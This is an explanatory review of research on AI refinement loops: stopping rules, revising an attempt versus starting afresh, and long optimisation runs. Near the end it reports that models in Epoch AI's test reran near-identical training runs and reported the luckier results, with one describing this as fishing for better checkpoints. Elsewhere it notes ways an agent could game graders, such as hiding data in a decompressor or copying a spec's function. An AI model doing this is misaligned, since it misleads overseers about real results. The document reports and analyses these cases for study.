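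In 24% of the failed runs, the agent spent most of its steps past recovery repairing the wrong problem. These runs accounted for 39% of all steps taken past recovery, with a median of 21 each. Another 15% of the failed runs mostly repeated the same approach, and only 18% stopped quickly. "Past recovery" is judged in hindsight and means only that the agent didn't recover, so these figures don't show that an observer could have identified the wasted steps at the time.

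More feedback alone would not have saved many of these failed runs. In 57.9% of them, the decisive error came from ignoring, forgetting or misreading information that the agent already had or could easily have checked. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs. But the agent responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs, and in only 37% of the failed runs before recovery became impossible.

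Successful recoveries were also shorter, with a median of 5 steps against 12 for failed ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents should limit how long they spend on a repair. The medians alone don't justify a particular limit, because they don't show how likely a repair is to succeed once it has already taken 12 steps. Failed repairs may also last longer because the tasks are harder.

Task difficulty distorts comparisons of whole runs. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 software issues. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But on the same issue, agents that succeeded took more steps than agents that failed, 44.0 on average against 39.6. Hard issues make every agent work longer, and the agents that solve them may be more thorough. A short limit on run length could therefore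 cut off useful checking.

### Choosing when to stop

If the chance of success on the next attempt keeps falling and every attempt costs the same, it is best to continue as long as that chance times the value of a solution exceeds the cost of an attempt. If a solved task in the worked example is worth $20 and an attempt costs $1, an attempt needs at least a 5% chance of success. Starting with 100 tasks, a sixth attempt at each of the 41 still unsolved costs $41 and solves tasks worth $45. A seventh round would cost $39 and solve tasks worth $34, so the loop should stop after six.

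This rule still gives up on 14 of the 75 tasks that the model could eventually solve. Nearly all of them are hard tasks, with p = 0.1, which look the same as impossible ones after six failures. The cutoff should often come sooner in practice, because later attempts tend to use more tokens. Gao and Peng (2025), in *More with Less*, note that a coding agent's token use grows quadratically with the number of turns, since the model has to reread a longer history each time.

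A fixed cap of two revisions would have lost 20 of the 119 repairs in Arimbur's experiment. Late successes also occur with current models. *Codoku* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in which coding agents fill in missing parts of programs, normally limits time, cost and requests. When its researchers doubled all three limits for GPT-5.6 Sol, to two hours, $30 and 256 requests, the model solved eight more cases out of 54. They call this a modest gain, but it could easily be worth the money if the solutions are valuable.

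A cap does less harm if the loop's current work is submitted when the cap is reached. *Scrouting* (2026) limited coding agents to 50 turns and $2 per attempt, and submitted whatever code change existed when a run hit the limit. These cut-off submissions accounted for 24 of Claude Opus 4.6's 158 successes and 33 of GPT-5.2's 139. About half of Claude's cut-off submissions and a third of GPT-5.2's were already correct.

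**Giving up on runs that look bad.** This would save a lot if a monitor could recognise such runs early. Srinivasan and colleagues tried several kinds of monitor, including a small language model trained for the purpose. They gave the monitors the first 20,000 tokens of a run, by which point most agents in their main data set had already run some tests. Shown one attempt that would succeed and one that would fail at the same task, the monitors rated the successful one higher only half the time, no better than a coin toss. They could sometimes tell hard tasks from easy ones, but a developer could make that judgement before paying for the run. (Whether to replace an abandoned run with a fresh one is a question for the next section.)

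The loop has a better reason to stop when the model repeats a program exactly. If the model sees only its latest program and feedback, and always chooses its most likely output, one exact repetition guarantees that the next program will be the same. If the model samples randomly, it may still produce something different, so the loop could allow two or three repetitions. The rule should apply to the whole result, not to single actions. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that agents retry the tool that has just failed in about 47% of cases, whether or not the run eventually succeeds.

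In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) used about 6,000 recorded runs of eight open models fixing software issues to test the effect of stopping an agent once its own tests pass. They scored the intermediate versions of the code with hidden tests, so they could calculate what each stopping rule would have saved and lost without rerunning the agents. In the mini-SWE-agent scaffold, Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands on average after its tests first passed, which took 42% of the cost of those runs. In at least 80% of them, it then submitted the version it already had when the tests passed.

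Stopping Qwen the first time the tests passed saved 24% to 31% of the total cost but lowered the success rate by up to 3.9 points. A more cautious rule was to stop only after the tests had passed twice on the same version. In 386 new runs, this saved 23% and lowered the success rate by 1.0 point, though the results don't rule out a drop of more than two points.

The loss from a rule that stops runs early is the product of three quantities: how often the rule stops a run, how often the code would have changed afterwards, and the share of those changes that would have repaired the code minus the share that would have broken it. The cautious rule lowered Qwen's success rate by 0.3 points across all its runs in mini-SWE-agent but by 2.8 points in SWE-agent, another scaffold. The later changes were about equally useful in both, but SWE-agent made them in 40% of the stopped runs and mini-SWE-agent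 in only 10%. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more programs than they repaired, so stopping early raised the success rate by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Developers can measure the first two quantities from ordinary runs but need held-out tests for the third.

Asking the model whether it has finished works poorly. At the first pass, Qwen submitted its code in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases. When it continued instead, its code already passed the hidden tests at least 61% of the time.

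## Revising an attempt or starting afresh

The budget for another revision could instead go to resampling, which means making a fresh, independent attempt at the same task. If a loop solves 80% of its tasks within five rounds, but five fresh attempts would also have solved 80%, revision has added nothing. A fair comparison therefore gives both methods the same budget and the same tests. If the loop can use a test to stop at a passing attempt, resampling must be able to use that test to select a passing attempt.

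In an early comparison, *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) found that having a model repair its own programs often did no better than using the same amount of computing to write new ones. Some later studies have favored revision and others fresh attempts, depending largely on what the model could see when it revised.

### The chance that a revision has to beat

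After a failed attempt, revision is the better next step if its chance of success divided by its cost is higher than that of a fresh attempt. Estimates of both chances have to account for the failure, because a task the model has already failed is probably harder than average.

Suppose a model has 100 easy tasks, on which each fresh attempt succeeds half the time, and 100 hard ones, on which it succeeds 5% of the time. The developer can't tell which are which. A first attempt at every task solves 27.5% of them and leaves about 50 easy and 95 hard ones unsolved. A second fresh attempt at these 145 would solve about 30, or 20.5%. If revision would solve 25% of them at the same cost, the developer should revise, and revision remains the better choice until it costs about 22% more than a fresh attempt. Comparing the 25% with the original 27.5% would wrongly favor starting afresh.

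A fresh attempt is even less likely to succeed after a failure when attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. If m is the average success rate and r is the previous section's correlation between attempts, a fresh attempt after one failure succeeds with probability m(1 − r). With m = 50% and r = 0.75, about the level that Srinivasan and colleagues found for coding agents, a fresh attempt would succeed after only 12.5% of failures, so even a mediocre reviser could do better.

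Their study also suggests that restarting a half-finished run because it looks unpromising is usually a mistake. Since the monitors couldn't distinguish good runs from bad ones on the same task, such a run is about as likely to succeed as its replacement, and it is already partly done. Restarting is better justified when a run exactly repeats an earlier program.

A developer with a fixed budget needs a slightly different measure. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, derive it for independent attempts that each cost c and succeed with chance p. A budget of C pays for C/c attempts, and the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^(C/c). The method least likely to fail is therefore the one with the highest value of

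−ln(1 − p) / c

When p is small, −ln(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so this amounts to dividing the chance of success by the cost. For larger values, the two measures can rank options differently. Suppose a coding agent run costs $1 and succeeds 60% of the time, while a single request to the model costs $0.15 and succeeds 10% of the time. Repeating until one succeeds costs an average of $1.67 with agent runs and $1.50 with single requests. But $3 buys either three agent runs, which have a 6% chance of all failing, or twenty requests, which have a 12% chance of all failing. The agent is the better choice for someone who can't spend more than $3.

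### Five attempts at Terminal-Bench

Wang and colleagues gave both methods five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Without tests, the model starting afresh chose among its attempts, while the revising model submitted its last version. With tests, either method could return any attempt that passed. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved.

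| | One attempt | Five fresh attempts | One attempt and four revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without tests | 68.2 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| With tests | 67.6 | 82.0 | 87.1 |

Without tests, fresh attempts did better than revision for all three models. GPT-5.4, for example, solved 79.2% of the tasks with fresh attempts and 73.0% with revision. With tests, revision did better for all three, by 3.5 to 6.2 percentage points. It did so without detailed error messages, since the paper describes the feedback as only a pass-or-fail verdict and a summary of the previous attempt.

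Revision's lead is modest, at three to six tasks per model, but it persisted when the researchers doubled the budget for Claude Opus 4.6 to ten attempts. With tests, revision then solved 93.1% of tasks and fresh attempts solved 88.7%. Without tests, neither method gained from the larger budget. Both methods had the same number of attempts, but their costs may have differed because a revision also requires a summary of the previous attempt.

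On another measure in the paper, fresh attempts beat revision when tests are used, by 82.0% to 76.9%. The figure for fresh attempts is the same as in the table, so it already reflects picking out an attempt that passed, but the figure for revision evidently doesn't. A user with a test can pick out a passing attempt in either case, so the table's comparison is fairer.

The study's main subject was a more ambitious loop that revises the agent scaffold (the "harness", in the paper's terms) instead of the answer. With tests, a version that improved a single scaffold across all the tasks solved 79.0% of them within five attempts, and a version that adapted the scaffold to each task solved 85.6%. Neither solved as many as simply revising the answers did.

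The shared scaffold also failed to help on new tasks. The researchers revised it using 45 tasks, used ten more to select the best version, and tested that version on the remaining 34. The average success rate on those 34 was 63.2% before and after the revisions. Many of the changes in the study recorded fixes for particular tasks, such as which version of a program to install. These fixes can save time on the same task but are of little use on a different one.

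Long games gave the opposite result. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with a human. With up to 2,000 actions per game, an agent that revised its play but kept a fixed scaffold averaged 43.3 with Claude Opus 4.8 and 21.1 with GPT-5.6 Terra. An agent that could revise its own scaffold averaged 77.5 and 38.2. On five longer games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, the average gain was 11%.

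Much of the benefit in ARC-AGI-3 came from small tools that the agents wrote. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading the symbols on the screen. When it could revise only its notes, it completed one of the six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it wrote one to compare the symbols pixel by pixel and completed all six levels in 256 actions. An agent can reuse such a tool on every later move, so writing one helps more in a long game than in a short task. These experiments didn't test fresh attempts, so they can't show whether starting the games again would have worked as well.

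### Staying too close to the first idea

Competitive programming gives the clearest results in favour of fresh attempts. Dong and Shigida used 216 problems from the contest website Codeforces, published after the models' release. They compared repeated single requests with one long run by SWE-agent, which could execute and debug its code in a terminal, and with three SWE-agent runs sharing the same budget. The repeated single requests solved more problems at every budget up to $2 per problem. They also solved more with the same number of requests, so the higher cost of the agent's longer prompts doesn't explain the result.

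Part of the fresh attempts' advantage may come from having many more chances to use a reliable grader, the official judge. There could be dozens of fresh programs for a problem, and it counted as solved if any of them passed. Each agent run apparently submitted only one final program, and before that the agent had to rely on its own tests.

The kind of task also affects the choice. A contest problem fits on a page and often depends on finding one key idea, so a fresh attempt throws away very little useful work. GPT-4.1 classified the faults in the failed agent runs, and the most common, at 19.3%, was an algorithm that was too slow, which small edits rarely fix. In another 7.4%, the agent cycled through variations of the same wrong approach.

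*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) investigates why revision does worse than starting afresh. The study tested models from the Gemini 2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families on 30 problems from a mathematics contest and 167 programming problems. Fresh attempts beat answers written in sequence on both sets.

One possible reason is that the researchers selected the best of the fresh attempts, by majority vote in mathematics and by tests in programming, but normally took the last answer in a sequence. When they applied the same selection to the sequences, the gap on programming narrowed but didn't close. Another possibility is that earlier answers make the prompt too long. To test this, they put up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code before each programming problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy barely changed,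 going from 62.2% to 63.2%.

There is good evidence for the remaining explanation, that models explore less once they have seen an earlier answer. When shown several earlier programs, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote much less reasoning, eventually under 2,000 tokens on average. Its successive programs were also more alike than programs it wrote independently. On one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the same program in its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts while the same test kept failing. In Qwen3-14B, some attention heads (components that determine which earlier text affects the next word) matched the new answer to the old ones, whether the old ones were right or wrong.

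Better feedback partly overcame this. In one condition, the models saw errors from the private tests as well as the public ones, so they always had some evidence of what was wrong. Revision then caught up with fresh attempts for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger of two DeepSeek models, but not for the smaller one. Most users wouldn't have such complete feedback. With public tests alone, a sequence could also end too early, when a program passed those tests but failed the private ones.

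### Separating the feedback from the old attempt

Revision has a much larger advantage in *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which compares up to five fresh attempts with a first attempt and up to four revisions, each made after feedback. One of its comparisons used 28 tasks that require specialist knowledge, such as reviewing a podcast against 18 requirements. Claude Opus 4.7 solved two of these tasks (7%) with fresh attempts and 14 (50%) with revision. No model solved more than 14% of the tasks with fresh attempts or more than 50% with revision.

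The feedback on these tasks came from a model that had read the grading criteria. The fresh attempts had no such help, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of revising. The published costs also leave out the model that wrote the critiques. A further experiment on the same kind of task shows how much the criteria mattered. It measured how many of a first attempt's failed requirements the best later attempt met.

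| What the model received | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempts) | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the verdict "failed" | 34.4% |
| Its earlier answers and a critique written without the criteria | 36.8% |
| Its earlier answers and a critique written with the criteria | 73.8% |

Revising without the criteria was no better than starting afresh. Almost all of the gain came from information about the grading criteria. Similarly, in RefineBench, showing a model the whole checklist brought most of the improvement.

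In programming, telling a model only that its code failed can be enough, because a capable model can work out why for itself. With only this feedback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 17 to 26 percentage points more problems by revising than by starting afresh. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, the two methods differed by at most 3.3 points. Some of the difference between models is probably due to resubmitting the same code. Across its coding runs, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the previous program, whereas Sonnet never resubmitted a program unchanged.

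In all these experiments, the model both receives feedback and sees its old attempt. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, come closer to separating the two. They had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model, write programs for a simulated robot arm that lifts and stacks cubes. They collected 252 failed programs and allowed up to five retries for each, returning the cubes to their original places every time.

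The feedback was a short fixed instruction for each type of failure, such as an order to grasp the object before lifting it. In most conditions the model wrote a new program without seeing the old one.

| Type of retry | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| New program, no feedback | 68.3% |
| New program, feedback on this failure | 85.3% |
| New program, feedback on a different type of failure | 86.1% |
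| New program, one fixed instruction per task | 86.1% |
| Edit of the failed program, feedback on this failure | 21.4% |

The feedback added 17 points when the model started afresh. With the same feedback, the model did far worse when it edited the old program than when it ignored that program. The wording of the request also differed, which may explain part of the drop. But an earlier analysis found that the model changed its programs less when it was editing, which fits the evidence from reasoning models.

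The feedback apparently didn't need to match the failure. Instructions written for other mistakes on the same task worked about as well, so their value seems to lie in general advice about the task. A developer could give that advice at the start. When Aphale and Singh did this in 700 new scenes, the success rate on the first attempt rose from 19.3% to 36.9%. After six attempts it was 92.4%, compared with 89.6% when the advice came only after a failure, a difference that could be due to chance. (The request itself was also worded differently.)

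Feedback that doesn't suit the task can do harm. The standard feedback was to grasp an object at its centre, but the robot has to hold a nut by its rim. On a nut-fitting task, the model recovered from 82.5% of failures with the feedback and 97.5% without it. The benefit may also be smaller for stronger models. A 32-billion-parameter version of the model recovered from the same 52 of 55 stacking failures with or without feedback.

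These results suggest keeping the lesson from a failed attempt and discarding the attempt. That works well for a short program, which the model can easily write again, but less well for a long answer that already meets most of its requirements. When Yen and colleagues replaced the earlier attempts with a summary, success rates on programming hardly changed, but they fell by 6.1 points on the specialist tasks and by 14.4 points on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. A model that can't see its old answer probably has to redo the parts it had already got right.

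Keeping the old answer doesn't fully protect those requirements either. For the same study, Claude Opus 5.5 classified 44% of 842 revisions as addressing all of the feedback. Many of these still failed because they broke something that had been correct, especially on tasks with long lists of requirements.

### Several short loops

A developer can also divide the budget among several independent loops, so that each one benefits from feedback but a bad first idea spoils only one of them. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, tested this on search puzzles with deliberate traps. In one, the model explores a tree of hidden rewards where some branches look promising early but lead to poor results. The models tended to commit to a branch and follow it to the end.

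GPT-5 achieved 63% of the highest possible reward on the tree puzzle when it used 48 queries in a single run. When 48 queries were split among four independent runs, its best result averaged 94%. Splitting helped most of the models on most of the puzzles, though GPT-5 did slightly worse with four runs on a logic puzzle. An ideal searcher would gain nothing from splitting, because one long run could make the same queries as four short ones. The gain therefore comes from the models' tendency to stick with an early idea.

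Whether splitting the budget helps depends on how quickly the returns from a long run diminish. Suppose that quadrupling the budget only doubles the chance of success. If one long run succeeds 20% of the time, a run with half the budget succeeds about 14% of the time, and at least one of two such runs succeeds about 26% of the time. Under this assumption, two short runs are better whenever the long run's chance of success is below about 83%. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which splitting helps when the chance of success is low enough.

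Splitting the rounds among several fresh attempts is a worse idea when each round builds on the results of earlier ones. *AHD Agent* (Lv, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a loop to design heuristics, which are quick approximate methods for problems such as planning delivery routes. Each design receives a numerical score, which gives the model feedback on whether a change helped even when the result is still far from ideal. On the two tasks used for this comparison, extending one session generally worked better than running several short sessions and taking the best result.

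Their system also had some protection against copying. They had trained the model to revise heuristics over many rounds, and the model could call a tool that measured how much a new program differed from its earlier ones. An ordinary model without such a tool might gain less from a long session. *WybeCoder* (2026), a paper on formally verified programs, likewise reports that the best balance between rounds and attempts depends on the total budget, and possibly on how the model was trained.

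In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), several independent teams of agents beat both the same number of agents working alone and one big team. Agents shared their work through a simple forum, but only within their own team. The teams' advantage over lone agents grew with the budget. The evidence is limited, with only 10 or 11 team runs per task, and the method needs a reliable way to identify the best team's result.

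The right balance also depends on the model, and a model's success with fresh attempts is a poor guide to how well it will use feedback. Across 26 combinations of model and benchmark, Yen and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.08) between the gain from four more fresh attempts and the gain from four rounds of feedback. So it is better to choose a model by trying it in the intended loop. Using a set of harder HumanEval problems, Yen and colleagues simulated a developer choosing among four models after a trial on ten tasks. The model chosen after a trial with five fresh attempts solved 70.8% of new tasks in a five-round loop, compared with 96.8% for the model chosen after a trial with one attempt and up to two revisions with feedback. The trial with feedback also cost about a fifth less.

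## Long runs towards an open-ended score

Many refinement loops aim to improve a number, such as a program's running time, the size of a compressed file or a model's training loss (a measure of its prediction errors). These loops have no pass mark and can continue for hours or weeks. Hard problems with an exact checker, such as unproved theorems, can need equally long runs, but these end when the checker accepts an answer.

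A numeric score measures partial progress that a pass/fail test misses. Suppose a revision cuts a program's running time from 60 seconds to 40. If the test is whether the program finishes within one second, both versions fail and the loop has no basis for choosing the second. If the score is the running time, the loop keeps the second version, and the next revision only has to beat 40 seconds.

Four conditions should make lasting gains more likely: room for a much better result, fine-grained feedback, a trustworthy measure and quick trials. *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 36 tasks designed along these lines. Each starts with a program that works but is far from optimal, and a human solution hidden from the agent shows that a much better one is possible. The final score comes from inputs the agent never sees. For tasks that involve training a model, the researchers kept the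 models small so that agents could fit several experiments into a time limit of 2 to 12 hours.

Where the goal is speed, the score is

½ × log(starting time / new time) / log(starting time / human solution's time)

with limits at 0 and 1. If the starting program takes 100 seconds and the human solution takes 10, cutting the time to 50 seconds scores 0.15, and cutting it again to 25 adds another 0.15. Every halving counts equally, so the score still registers progress late in a run, when the savings in seconds are small.

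### Keeping only the changes that help

The best-known loop of this kind is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. A coding agent tries to improve a script that trains a small language model:

1. Run the original script for five minutes and record the score.
2. Change the script and save the new version.
3. Train for five minutes and read the score.
4. If the score improved, keep the change. Otherwise, restore the previous version.
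5. Log the result and go back to step 2, without asking anyone whether to continue.

The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text that it didn't train on, so lower is better. VibeCodeHQ, a website about AI coding, gives a sample of the log:

| Change | Bits per byte | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 0.9979 | Keep |
| Higher learning rate | 0.9932 | Keep |
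| Smaller batch size | 1.0013 | Discard |

Garry's List calculates that a five-minute limit allows about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight. The limit also makes changes comparable, whether they enlarge the model or speed up training. But according to Verdent, the winning settings suit the graphics processor (GPU) used and may not be the best on another.

In one session of 126 experiments, the score improved from 0.9979 to 0.9697 (lower is better). The agent judged every change on the same text, so part of that gain could be luck or overfitting to the grader. A later test on a larger model is better evidence of a real gain. Fortune (2026) reports that an agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. When Karpathy applied all 20 to the larger model, training time fell by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*. About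 3% of the experiments produced a useful change, which is practical when each one takes a few minutes.

A loop that keeps only improvements can get stuck, because it discards any change that does harm alone but would help in combination with another. Evolutionary search reduces this risk by keeping a population of programs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) repeatedly picked programs from its population, had a language model modify them, scored the results automatically and added the promising ones to the population, so a program that wasn't the best could still lead to a better one. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs. Xu and colleagues note that such heavily engineered systems make it hard to isolate what the model itself contributes.

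### Guardrails for speed and size

The data scientist Max Woolf has published the prompts for a similar loop. *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries* (Woolf, 2026) describes how he had agents reimplement machine-learning algorithms in Rust, a programming language known for speed. The first was UMAP, which reduces data with many variables to a few. The agent wrote benchmarks for inputs of several sizes, because a change that speeds up small inputs can slow down large ones. It ran them with a tool that calculates whether a difference in speed is statistically significant.

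Woolf first told Claude Opus 4.5 to continue until the code was as fast as it could be. It adjusted a few settings, gained little speed and stopped. Woolf then told it to measure a baseline before changing anything and make every benchmark at least 1.2 times faster, ideally as fast as possible. The prompt also prohibited tampering with the benchmarks and adding "unsafe" code, which bypasses some of Rust's memory protections. The agent passed the 1.2 target and kept going. A minimum target can therefore help an open-ended loop, as long as reaching it doesn't end the run.

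Woolf repeated the process with newer models and reports cumulative speedups of 2 to 20 times, depending on the domain. Successive speedups multiply, so four improvements of 1.2 times each would slightly more than double the speed, and reaching a 20-fold speedup would take 17.

A speed benchmark also needs a check that the program's output is correct. In *Autoresearch, Claude and Constrained Optimization* (Smith, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a file-compression program, and a script compressed and decompressed each sample file. The decompressed file had to match the original bit for bit, and each step had to finish within 300 seconds. Smith ran ten rounds at about $4 each, then tested the program on new files in case it had become too specialised for the samples. The first round produced a standard compression method, and the other nine only extended it.

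Smith's score was the total size of the compressed files divided by the total size of the originals, which gives large files more weight. Shrinking a 150-megabyte file by 2% improves the score as much as compressing a 3-megabyte file to nothing. A loop working towards this score gains little from compressing small files better, even if users mostly have small files.

A compression score must also count the size of the decompression program, or an agent could hide the text inside it. Vals AI, a company that tests models, includes the program's size in the score for its 24-hour compression task. The best result, from Claude Fable 5.2, was 1.2505 bits per byte at a cost of $443. That is less than 0.6% above the 1.2435 achieved by NNCP, an existing compressor.

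### What additional hours bring

Anthropic's hiring test for performance engineers shows how one score changes with hours of model time. Candidates speed up a program for a simulated computer chip, and the score is the number of clock cycles it takes, so lower is better. A simulator counts the cycles, which avoids the noise of timing a real machine. Hume (2026), in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, gives these results for Claude Opus 4.5:

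| Set-up | Clock cycles |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Claude Code session | 1,790 |
| Anthropic's scaffold for long runs, 2 hours | 1,579 |
| Same scaffold, 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
| Improved scaffold, "many hours" | 1,363 |

The first result roughly matched the best human performance within two hours. Another nine and a half hours in the long-run scaffold cut the cycle count by 6%. The improved scaffold cut it by a further 8%, though some of that may have come from a longer run. The model mattered more than the extra hours or the improved scaffold. The older Claude Opus 4 still needed 2,164 cycles after many hours, more than its successor needed after an ordinary session.

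During one test, Claude Opus 4.5 met the passing threshold in under an hour and then stopped because it concluded that the chip's memory speed made further progress impossible. Most human candidates reach the same conclusion. The model found a way around the limit only after Hume told it what cycle count was achievable.

Stopping too early is a common problem. Xu and colleagues tested 17 models on *AutoLab* and found that final scores depended more on how persistently an agent measured and revised its program than on how good its first attempt was. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.68, well ahead of the next model at 0.50. Several others gave up after little exploration or used all their time without producing a valid program. (Persistence may partly be a result of success, since an agent that keeps finding improvements has a reason to continue.)

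The largest set of long runs comes from ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), which has 134 tasks in areas such as science, software and formal mathematics. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 out of 100 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve. The average best score after time t closely follows the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here S_max is the ceiling the score approaches, t_mid is the time taken to reach half of that ceiling, and β sets how steep the curve is. Each doubling of the time multiplies the ratio of the score achieved to the score remaining by 2^β. If β is 1, a loop that has reached half its ceiling will get to 67% of it after one doubling, then 80%, 89% and 94%. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before and brings a smaller gain.

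The researchers could predict the average score for the second half of a 12-hour run from the first 6.5 hours, with a typical error of less than one point. A developer with a single task can't rely on such a forecast, because individual runs stall and then jump. In one run, GPT-5.5 tried to reproduce a published analysis of gravitational waves. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised the best score by at least 0.1 points, but together they took it from 42.8 to 67.0. The largest jump came in the fifth hour, after separate scores for each part of the analysis had shown which part was weakest, which a single overall score would not have done.

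Late jumps also occur in shorter loops. *AutoPDEBench* (2026), in which agents design neural networks to solve equations from physics, normally allows five rounds. When the researchers extended three tasks to 30 rounds, results on one improved considerably after round 10, once the agent had found better network designs. The agent mostly made minor adjustments on the other two, and struggled to improve at all on one of them.

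In a long run, the agent can also benefit from what it has already built and learned. On 17 *EdgeBench* tasks, one continuous 12-hour run by Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0, while the best of six separate two-hour runs averaged 36.1. Restarting on these tasks meant discarding hours of useful work, unlike on short contest problems.

### Problems with an exact checker

*WybeCoder* divides a proof into parts so that progress can accumulate over rounds, even though a proof checker only accepts or rejects a complete proof. Its agents write a program together with a proof that it meets a specification, a formal description of what the program should do. They also write invariants, statements that must remain true each time a loop in the program repeats. An automatic solver handles the routine parts of the proof, and separate agents work on the rest in Lean. If an agent concludes that its part is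 unprovable, it can request a change to the program. Completed parts carry over to the new version where they still apply.

Dividing the work this way didn't always help. On Verina, a set of verified-programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.1% when a single agent revised its work in response to Lean's error messages, with up to 16 independent runs of 32 turns each. It solved 66.7% with divided proofs, even though it was allowed more turns. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better with divided proofs, at 57.7% against 55.6%. The method looked more useful on long proofs, such as one for the sorting algorithm Heapsort, where it kept making progress over hundreds of requests to the model.

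The most famous long run so far produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, in prose and in Lean, that a smooth flow can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning a point where the equations break down. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). Formal verification took another 17 hours, according to Cole's *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026). If so, Lean probably confirmed the finished argument rather than guiding the search for it.

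An exact checker is especially valuable in a run of this size, because with so many attempts an unreliable grader will accept some bad proofs. If a grader wrongly accepts one bad proof in a thousand, it will accept ten out of 10,000 on average. Barring a bug in the checker, Lean rejects any proof with a gap in its reasoning, however many attempts the agents make.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement is the intended one. OpenAI's theorem allows an outside force to act on the fluid, which the official prize problem permits if the force is smooth. If the formal version had left out the smoothness requirement, a model could have chosen any flow that becomes infinite and defined the force as whatever makes the equations balance. Lean would have accepted the proof, but the theorem would have been trivial. A mathematician therefore still has to read the statement, although that is far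 less work than checking the whole proof. Lean also can't settle who deserves credit, the subject of the controversy mentioned in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

Verified programs have the same weakness. One Verina specification, for counting the numbers below a threshold, already contains a function that counts them. A model can copy that function into its answer, which makes the proof trivial. *WybeCoder* therefore requires programs that compute the result step by step. It enforces this rule with a language model, which, unlike the proof checker, can misjudge an answer.

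### Improving a method and inventing one

Claude Fable 5 looked for better ways to train language models in two experiments, with very different results. The first was a contest to train a small model to a fixed level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models. The starting method took 3,290 steps, and the best human result was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 3,010 steps after one day and 2,726 after 8.7 days, closing 82% of the gap between the starting method and the best human result. It saved about as many steps on the first day (280) as in the next 7.7 days (284).

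To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times from fixed starting points and beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries, so the gains are probably real. But the company usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising, so the 82% came from a good run rather than a typical one.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the second experiment, in which the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI models could find a new training method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to find one as good as the method in a recent human paper that neither had seen. The human method, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), turns written feedback, such as error messages, into a detailed training signal.

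After accounting for its slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying earlier techniques. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the luckier results. Claude Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

The most important difference between the two experiments is probably the task. In the contest, an agent could accumulate many small adjustments, and Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run. Epoch AI's test required an idea that small adjustments may never lead to. The stricter check in the first experiment probably helped too, because an agent would have gained very little by repeating a run until it got lucky. Lack of computing power doesn't explain the difference in results. Eight GPUs running for 8.7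 days come to about 1,700 GPU-hours, so Claude Fable 5 had more in the experiment where it failed, though the GPUs may not have been equally fast.

| Loop | Headroom | Fine-grained feedback | Trustworthy measure | Cheap trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | Yes | Yes | Fairly: gains carried over to a larger model | Yes |
| Woolf's Rust code | Yes | Yes | For speed, but not for correct output | Yes |
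| Anthropic's hiring test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *WybeCoder* | Yes | Yes, with divided proofs | Yes, if the specification is sound | Yes |
| Navier–Stokes | Yes | Unclear | Yes, for the finished proof | No |
| Training contest | Yes | Yes, but noisy | Yes, with eight runs | Fairly |
| Epoch AI's test | Yes | Yes, but noisy | Not when the agent picks the best rerun | No |

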